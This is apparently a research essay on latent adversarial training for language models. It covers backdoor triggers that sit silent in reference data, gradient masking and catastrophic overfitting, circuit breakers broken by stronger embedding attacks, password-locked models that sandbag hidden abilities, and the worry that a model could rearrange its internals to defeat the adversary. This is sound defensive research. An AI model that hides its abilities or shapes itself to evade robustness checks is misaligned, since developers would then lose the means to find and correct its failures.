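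Ordinary adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the implausible noise, which the classifier has to learn to ignore while also learning the letters. If the same holds for language models, training on plausible perturbations should reduce a model's abilities less than training on arbitrary ones.

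Training on realistic attacks does not replace training on ordinary ones, however. Classifiers that made fewer mistakes on normal pictures were no more robust to ordinary attacks, and combining the two kinds of adversarial training increased accuracy but reduced robustness. This matters because anyone can submit any combination of pixels, including an unrealistic picture. Similarly, a user can type the strings that GCG finds into a language model, even though they look like gibberish and rarely occur on web pages. An adversary limited to activations typical of web pages could miss the activations these strings cause.

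The benefit of realistic attacks also depended on the generator. Nobody knows the true manifold for photographs and scans, so the team trained generators to approximate it. Training against attacks made with these generators clearly helped with handwritten characters, but much less with pictures of clothing or faces. For characters and clothing, the team recovered the benefit without a learned generator by letting the adversary choose shifts, rotations and other changes known to preserve what a picture shows. The closest equivalent for text is to let the adversary choose among rewordings of a request, as MixAT does.

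### Plausible states with the wrong meaning

A realistic change can also alter the correct label. If the adversary keeps changing a picture of a 5, it may end up with a realistic 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the original class is still the most probable for the changed picture. To ensure this, they trained a separate generator for each class, so that an attack on a 5 could only produce other 5s.

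Language models need the same precaution. The activation of a cake request is reachable, typical and consistent, so it passes every test of plausibility. An adversary that changes the bomb request's activation into the cake request's therefore still creates the contradiction described earlier. GLP would not prevent this, because it was trained on all kinds of web text without labels. The developer would need a reference set containing only harmful requests, so that the adversary could move from one harmful request to another but not to a harmless one.

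Such a set would have to cover the whole range of harmful requests, including disguised ones, because a narrow set would confine the adversary to the kinds of request the developer already knew about. It would also need careful labels near the boundary, where harmful and harmless requests are most alike.

### Weighting situations by their probability

The methods so far either forbid a state or repair it. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger suggests a softer rule, in which the adversary may propose any situation but unlikely situations count for less. The adversary offers a pseudo-input α, such as "the text contains the factors of RSA-2048". Let B stand for unacceptable behaviour, and let all probabilities refer to the inputs that the model will meet in deployment. Hubinger's approximation is then

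$$P(B)\approx\max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha)\,P(B\mid\alpha)$$

Suppose that one input in a million contains the factors and that the model always misbehaves on those inputs. The probability of such an input, multiplied by the probability that the model misbehaves on it, is one in a million. If a tenth of all inputs ask for a poem and the model misbehaves on one poem request in a billion, the product is only one in ten billion, so the adversary should propose the factors. The developer no longer has to ban descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the product is negligible if such inputs practically never occur.

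In a footnote, Hubinger writes that the approximation is exact if and only if some permitted description fits all the inputs on which the model misbehaves and no others. A reader disputed the "only if". If the only permitted description fits every input, then P(α) = 1 and P(B | α) = P(B), so their product is exactly P(B), even if the model behaves well on nearly all of these inputs. The reader proposed instead the condition that the best description must cover every case of misbehaviour.

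The product is the probability that the input fits the description and the model misbehaves. It equals P(B) only if practically no misbehaviour happens outside the description. If a model has two unrelated triggers, each present in one input in a million, and the adversary can describe only one of them, the product includes only half of the risk. Even when the product equals P(B), it may not be useful. The description "any input" covers all misbehaviour but leaves the developer with the original problem of estimating how often the model misbehaves.

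A latent adversary could follow the same idea by paying for improbability instead of for distance. With p for the probability density of real activations and λ for the price, it would solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\delta)+\lambda\log p(h+\delta)$$

If the developer assumes that real activations follow a normal distribution, −log p(h) equals a constant plus half the squared length of the whitened activation, so the penalty grows with the whitened distance from the average activation. A more realistic model of the activations would give a different penalty.

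Hubinger's version relies on an overseer, such as a person who can consult the model, to estimate the probabilities, and it requires those estimates to be well calibrated for deployment. Calibration is difficult because the overseer can't produce sample texts containing the factors to see what the model does with them. Hubinger thinks it may still be manageable, since the overseer only has to judge conditions that affect the model's behaviour.

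The probability in deployment can also be very different from the frequency in past text. A secret trigger may not appear on any web page, yet the person who planted it intends to use it. And a rare catastrophe may matter more than a common nuisance. Hubinger notes that the formula can allow for this by using the expected harm instead of the probability.

### Triggers that are silent in the reference data

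All these methods measure plausibility against a reference set, and a hidden trigger is usually missing from that set. They can therefore rate the state that the adversary most needs to find as the least plausible.

The RSA-2048 switch described in the comments on *Latent Adversarial Training* turns on at 20. If its standard deviation over the reference texts is 0.01, an adversary limited to a whitened ball of radius 2 can move it by only 0.02, whereas an ordinary ball of radius 20 would let the adversary flip it. If the switch never varies over those texts, whitening holds it constant, and training doesn't remove the failure however large the radius.

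Images also have directions in which ordinary data never varies. In the collection of handwritten characters that Stutz and colleagues used, some background pixels never change, so a picture in which one of them does has zero probability. *BadNets* (2017) describes backdoors that make a classifier of handwritten digits mistake one digit for another when a single pixel is changed. Across 90 such attacks, at least 99.91 per cent of the altered pictures received the attacker's label. If the trigger pixel is dark in every ordinary picture, a generator trained on ordinary pictures will never brighten it, so an adversary working through that generator cannot find the backdoor.

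A large reference set is less reassuring than it seems. Hubinger calculates how likely a model is to misbehave in m uses after behaving well in n trials of the same kind. If every rate of misbehaviour was equally likely beforehand, the answer is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

The same formula applies to a direction that has been inactive in n texts. If it has been inactive in a million texts, the probability that it becomes active at least once in a billion uses is 99.9 per cent. The starting assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but models with many users process far more text than any reference set contains.

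### Wider data and a variance floor

The obvious reply is to widen the reference set by adding other languages, known jailbreaks and guesses at possible triggers. Whitening makes poor use of such additions, however. If a feature is either on or off, is on in a share p of the reference texts and is unrelated to the other features, the number of standard deviations needed to switch it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

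The table compares two penalties for switching the feature on. One is half the squared whitened length of the change, and the other is −log p, where p is the feature's actual frequency.

| Share of texts with the feature | Standard deviations needed | Price under whitening | Price from actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 51 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 9.2 |
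| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 13.8 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

A whitened ball of radius 2 is thus only just large enough to switch on or off a feature that half of all texts have, and far too small for one that appears in one text in a hundred. A normal distribution describes such on-off features badly, because it treats a jump from 0 to 20 as an extreme case of the small fluctuations around 0. A model that had learned both the on and off states would make rare features much easier to reach. This is the best argument for learned models of activations, although a model trained on a billion activations may still learn little about a feature that occurs in a thousand of them.

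The developer can also include rare kinds of text in the reference set far more often than they occur in use. If texts with a suspected trigger make up 1 per cent of the set, the adversary needs 10 deviations instead of 1,000. But this works only for triggers that resemble something the developer thought of, and it doesn't change the last row of the table.

Another response is to set a variance floor, like the minimum in the scaling method of Casper and colleagues. The developer treats every direction as if its standard deviation were at least τ, so the adversary can perturb activations somewhat in every direction. If τ is 10, a whitened ball of radius 2 reaches the switch that turns on at 20. But in the earlier example with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the same floor raises the smaller to 10, and whitening no longer has any effect.

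The floor also opens every other silent direction, including those that are silent because no text could ever use them. In the example with three numbers, switching on the trigger takes a whitened length of 1/τ, while switching on French in an English text takes

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}}$$

For τ = 0.1, these lengths are 10 and 7.1, so the adversary reaches the impossible state in two languages before the trigger. The same is true for every floor below 0.71, the largest standard deviation in the example. At 0.71, the trigger and that state are equally far away, as they were without whitening. No floor lets the adversary reach the trigger without also letting it reach that state.

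The objection is less serious if the adversary doesn't need to find the switch. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests probably has to act, in some later layer, on the same activations that determine whether the model refuses or answers ordinary requests. Those activations vary widely in any reference set that contains both harmful and harmless requests, so a whitened adversary can reproduce the trigger's effect without finding the switch. This reasoning doesn't apply when the behaviour is as unusual as its trigger. The nonsensical sentences that Casper and colleagues planted in Llama-2, for example, may depend on directions that ordinary text never uses.

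A developer could also combine two adversaries, as Stutz and colleagues did for images, using plausible perturbations for most examples and unrestricted ones for the rest. The unrestricted adversary could still perturb activations along the silent directions. But it would need a radius of 20 to flip the switch in the example, and that radius would also let it move activations by 20 in any other direction, which may be enough to turn a bomb request into a cake request.

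## False robustness when the attack fails to find the worst perturbation

The budget ε limits where the adversary may look for harmful perturbations, but projected gradient descent (PGD) can miss the worst ones even when ε is large. Training then corrects only the failures PGD finds, and testing with the same attack makes the model look robust.

### Climbing the wrong way

Suppose that the adversary can change a single number by any δ from −1 to 1, and that the loss is

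$$L(\delta)=-\delta+8\max(0,\ \delta-0.5)$$

At δ = 0 the loss is 0. To the left it rises slowly and reaches 1 at δ = −1. To the right it first falls to −0.5 at δ = 0.5, then climbs steeply to 3 at δ = 1. Gradient ascent from 0 therefore goes left and stops at the edge with a loss of 1. Nothing looks wrong, because the loss rose at every step and the search converged. A search that starts at 0.8 goes right and reaches a loss of 3.

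More steps from 0 don't help, because the search is already at the edge. A larger budget doesn't help either, because with ε = 2 the search from 0 finds a loss of 2, while the worst loss is 10. Random starting points help. A quarter of the original interval lies to the right of 0.5, where a search reaches the higher peak, so ten random starts all miss that peak only 5.6 per cent of the time.

This remedy can fail in activation space. Suppose the activation has 4,096 numbers, the adversary may move it anywhere within a ball of radius 1, and the loss depends on one direction in the way just described. Typically about 1/64 of a random perturbation's length lies along that direction, so almost every random start is close to 0, and the attack climbs the wrong way from there. The probability of starting beyond 0.5 is less than 1 in 10²⁵⁵. A developer could run a million restarts, get a loss of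 1 every time and wrongly conclude that this is the maximum.

### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers call this problem gradient masking. A model seems robust because its gradients mislead the attack, although bad perturbations still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust against attackers who know everything about the network.

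Seven of the defences relied on gradients that an attack could not use. Some contained operations without a meaningful gradient, some added randomness that made any single gradient unreliable, and some used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Using better searches with the original budgets, the team broke six defences completely and one partly. On their own, the six classified at most 9 per cent of the attacked images correctly.

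One of the other two defences, ordinary adversarial training with PGD, still classified 47 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the team found no sign of masking. This is encouraging for latent adversarial training, which works on the same principle. However, adversarial training can produce masking if its search for perturbations is too crude.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The crudest gradient search takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

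$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, finds the worst perturbation if the slope of the loss is the same everywhere within the budget. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against FGSM attacks with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. They then tested the classifiers with 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) from each of ten random starting points.

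| Attack used in training | Ordinary images correct (%) | Correct under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step from zero | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The budget was the same in every row, so the differences come from the search. Wong and colleagues called the collapse to zero "catastrophic overfitting".

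Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse. Within about one pass through the training images, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to 0, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. A developer who monitored only the one-step attack would have thought the model had become twice as robust.

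Testing on new images doesn't reveal the problem if the developer uses the same attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a similar collapse in which accuracy under the one-step attack rose on test images as well, because the model had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images. The paper also reports a collapse with a different one-step attack.

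To see why the attack stopped working, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured what they call gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the original image gave almost no information about the slope elsewhere in the budget. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient keeps its direction over three quarters of the interval and reverses over the rest, which gives an alignment of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

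The pair found the same collapse in a network with only four filters (small pattern detectors). One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts worked because they made the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that random starts helped mainly by shortening the average perturbation, since a single gradient is a better guide over shorter distances. When they stopped training early in both cases, a single step of 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.35 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60 per cent for random starts.

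Random starts prevented a collapse up to ε = 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0. Training with two steps of PGD also collapsed at larger values of ε. A search that works for a small ε can therefore fail for a larger one, so a developer who loosens the limits during training, as Jermyn suggested, may also have to improve the search.

### Whether training needs a strong search

Wong and colleagues concluded that a developer needs a strong attack for testing but not for training. Their best evidence comes from small networks that classify handwritten digits, for which they could calculate the exact worst case. At ε = 0.1, a network trained with one-step attacks was provably correct on 96.8 per cent of images, and one trained with PGD on 96.7 per cent. The first network's accuracy under PGD was 97.53 per cent, so PGD missed a harmful perturbation on at most about 0.7 per cent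 of images.

There is also a little evidence from language models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with a one-step version of their CAPO method. The success rate of GCG fell by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points after the usual ten-step training, a difference of four of 40 requests. GCG is not the training attack, so it would probably have exposed a complete collapse in robustness. But this was one model, one budget and one test attack, and the collapses in image classifiers appeared only above a certain ε.

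### How the search can fail on activations

An adversary whose steps are too few or too small may never reach the edge of its budget, as with the published settings for Mistral-7B. Steps that are too large can make δ jump across a narrow peak without landing on it.

The loss can also be too flat for the search to make progress. If the adversary maximises the probability p of a harmful answer, and p starts at one in a billion, then the slope of p with respect to the answer's log-odds, p(1 − p), is also about one in a billion. A search that moves in proportion to the slope will hardly move. The slope of log p is 1 − p, or almost 1, which is one reason to maximise log p instead. Rounding can make the problem worse. In float16, a common 16-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a slope of 10⁻⁹ becomes exactly zero, and the search can't recover a direction from it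 by taking larger steps.

The attack loss that Sheshadri and colleagues use contains the term −log(1 − P(c)), where P(c) is the probability of the refusal. The 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds every probability above about 0.998 to 1. If a program calculates the term directly in this format, it takes the logarithm of zero when the model refuses most confidently, and the term becomes infinite.

Further arithmetic with infinite values can produce "not a number" (NaN) results, which spread to every later calculation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that handling NaN values was key to stable training. How they are handled also matters for robustness, because if a program replaces a faulty perturbation with zero, the model trains on the plain request, and the low loss looks like successful resistance.

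### Circuit breakers under a better attack

A defence can also make the worst perturbation harder to find by changing how a model represents harmful content. Circuit breakers, which Zou and other researchers introduced in 2024, redirect the model's activations for such content so that it can no longer continue it coherently. The original evaluation included an embedding attack with no limit on perturbation size, which succeeded on only 15.7 per cent of requests for Mistral-7B and 9.6 per cent for Llama-3 8B. These figures were suspiciously low, because such an attack should be able to force almost any output, as Fort's experiments suggest.

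In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the evaluation with a better search. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Model with circuit breakers | Original evaluation | Some improvements | All improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.7 | 57.2 | 100 |
| Llama-3 8B | 9.6 | 51.7 | 100 |

The original attack had no budget either, so a larger ε cannot explain the change. Part of the final increase may come from scoring, because the attack gets 20 responses per request in the last column. But the figures in the middle column, without this advantage, are already several times the original ones. Schwinn and Geisler also checked samples of the automatic judge's verdicts by hand and found more missed successes than false ones.

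The same search succeeded on every request against three models without circuit breakers. The result therefore shows that the original evaluation overstated robustness to embedding attacks. It doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless against typed prompts, because people who use a company's chatbot can't alter its embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the attack mainly as a sanity check.

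*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) shows how a fixed attack can give a misleading result on the same kind of defence. The models it studies hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In a plain locked model, a fixed change to the activations recovered 99 per cent of the hidden ability. In models that also had circuit breakers, the same change recovered −11 per cent, meaning performance got worse. Even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19 per cent.

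According to the paper, the redirection happens again on every pass through the network, so later layers undo any fixed change made before them. The paper claims only that the fixed changes it tested fail, and cites Schwinn and Geisler as evidence that attacks optimised for each input can still succeed. The −11 per cent result is therefore weak evidence that the ability is inaccessible.

An evaluation can also make an attack look more successful than it was. On another model with circuit breakers, a multiple-choice test overstated how much ability the attack had recovered, because the model had to produce only one letter and circuit breakers disrupt longer text. A developer has to look at complete answers to measure either success or failure.

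### Checking the search

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a developer suspect masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack with no access to the model's internals succeeds more often than one with full access.
- An attack without a budget fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures where a gradient search finds none.
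- A much larger ε hardly raises the success rate.

A perfect search would never produce any of these results. The original evaluation of circuit breakers showed the third. But a model can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

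The one-dimensional loss shows how a bad search can pass checks for gradient masking. As ε grows from 1 to 2, the loss found by the search from 0 rises from 1 to 2, as expected of a working search, and with no limit on ε it grows without bound. Xhonneux and colleagues ran an unlimited attack on their trained models, found that the attack loss fell to zero for all of them, and concluded that masking was not an issue. Their check rules out gradients that are useless everywhere, but it does not show that the search finds the worst perturbation inside a small ball, since an unlimited search can succeed by leaving that ball.

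If random noise of length ε causes more failures than the gradient search, the search is defective. But the developer learns little if the noise causes no failures, because so little of its length lies along any particular harmful direction.

Adding steps and restarts until the result stops changing is a better check. Wong and colleagues tested a one-step-trained classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and its accuracy fell only from 43.46 per cent with one restart to 43.43 per cent with ten. This stability is convincing only if the starting points differ in ways that affect the search. For a language model, a developer could start some runs from perturbations that move the activation towards those of other prompts, including known jailbreaks, instead of using random noise alone.

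These checks are also useful during training. Wong and colleagues rescued some failing runs by measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch and stopping just before the collapse, although this lowered ordinary accuracy by more than ten points. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, the average PGD loss was never more than 5 per cent above the one-step loss before the collapse, so a sudden gap between the two is a good warning sign. They also added a penalty for poor gradient alignment, which prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255 but made training about three times as slow. A developer could measure alignment around activations in the same way, though high alignment at random points would not rule out a narrow peak in the loss elsewhere.

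### When tokens succeed and the bounded attack fails

Sometimes a prompt made of real tokens breaks a model that withstands every bounded attack on its activations. Either the budget excludes the state that the prompt produces, or the search missed a harmful state inside the budget. Suppose that x is the plain request, that x′ is the successful prompt, and that both have the same number of tokens. At the attacked layer, the perturbation that reproduces x′ is

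$$\delta^*=f(x')-f(x)$$

If δ* is no longer than ε, the ball contains a known harmful state and the search has failed. If δ* is longer, the ball excludes that state, but the search may still have missed others inside it. The developer can then enlarge the ball until it contains δ* and run the search twice, once from zero and once from δ*. The second run starts from a perturbation that already succeeds, so if the first finds nothing comparable, the search is inadequate at that radius.

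The developer can also start at δ* and gradually shrink the ball back to ε, letting the search adjust the perturbation at each step. If the attack still succeeds at ε, the original search missed a harmful state. If it stops succeeding before the radius reaches ε, the budget probably excludes this failure, although a better search might have found a perturbation that still worked.

In the one-dimensional example, let the token solution be at δ = 0.9, where the loss is 2.3, and let ε be 0.6. The search from 0 finds a loss of 0.6, which is the maximum in this interval, so the attack misses the token solution because the budget is too small. Raising ε to 0.9 brings the token solution into the interval, but the search from 0 still misses it and finds a loss of only 0.9.

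Real prompts rarely fit this comparison exactly. A developer can pad a plain request with neutral tokens to match a prompt that has a string appended, but PAIR's rewordings can change every position and the length. Sometimes the budget alone is enough to show that the attack prompts lie outside the ball. Most PAIR attacks still succeeded against the Mistral-7B model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAT, but its training budget was only a small fraction of the typical distance between unrelated embeddings. The ball therefore excluded almost any change of wording, and even a perfect search could not have reproduced PAIR's prompts at that layer.

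### Hidden structure or real robustness

A weak search might overlook a failure, or worse, training could rearrange the model so that the search no longer finds it. A reader raised this worry about scrambled internals in a comment under *Latent Adversarial Training*, and Jermyn replied with the hope that the model would become "actually robust" instead.

Catastrophic overfitting can make the training attack fail without the model knowing anything about its own activations. This matters because another commenter doubted that the Agent, the model in training, could scramble itself, which it could do deliberately only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. An image classifier has no plan to deceive anyone, but ordinary gradient descent changed it until the training attack stopped working. In the four-filter network, a single filter was enough to make the attack fail.

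The same experiments also give Jermyn's hope some support. With a budget of 8/255 in both cases, training against one-step attacks that started from zero perturbation produced a classifier with no robustness to PGD, while training against seven-step attacks produced one that classified half of the attacked images correctly. Whether training led to masking or to real resistance depended on how well the adversary searched. The experiments used small photographs and ten classes, and failures may be able to stay hidden in many more ways in a language model.

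Later in the discussion, the reply to a similar worry was that the Surgeon, Jermyn's name for the adversary, can always be made stronger, and that the difficulty is keeping it from becoming so strong that no well-behaved model can withstand it. A reader questioned whether a Surgeon of limited size could be made arbitrarily strong. The Surgeon can be strengthened by increasing ε or by searching better within the same ε. Increasing ε can make the training objective impossible to satisfy, but a better search cannot, because a model that behaves well everywhere in the ε-ball withstands even a perfect search. A better search takes more computing time, and it can still reveal that the chosen ball was too large from the start.

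Sheshadri and colleagues say their results on language models support, but do not confirm, the idea that latent training removes the circuits behind harmful behaviour. Their unlearning experiments give reason for caution. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget dangerous biology by raising its loss on texts about the subject, then retrained it for up to 20 steps on two of those texts. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions on the subject that it answered correctly, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

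| Unlearning | After unlearning (%) | After retraining on two texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without latent attacks | 37.4 | 63.0 |
| With latent attacks | 26.9 | 55.4 |

The original model scored 62.5 per cent. Two texts could hardly teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived even where the score had fallen almost to chance. Across two unlearning methods and two subjects, retraining closed 74.7 per cent of the gap to the original model when unlearning did not include latent attacks, and 59.9 per cent when it did. Retraining changes the weights, which a prompt cannot do, so these figures do not show that a prompt could bring the knowledge back.
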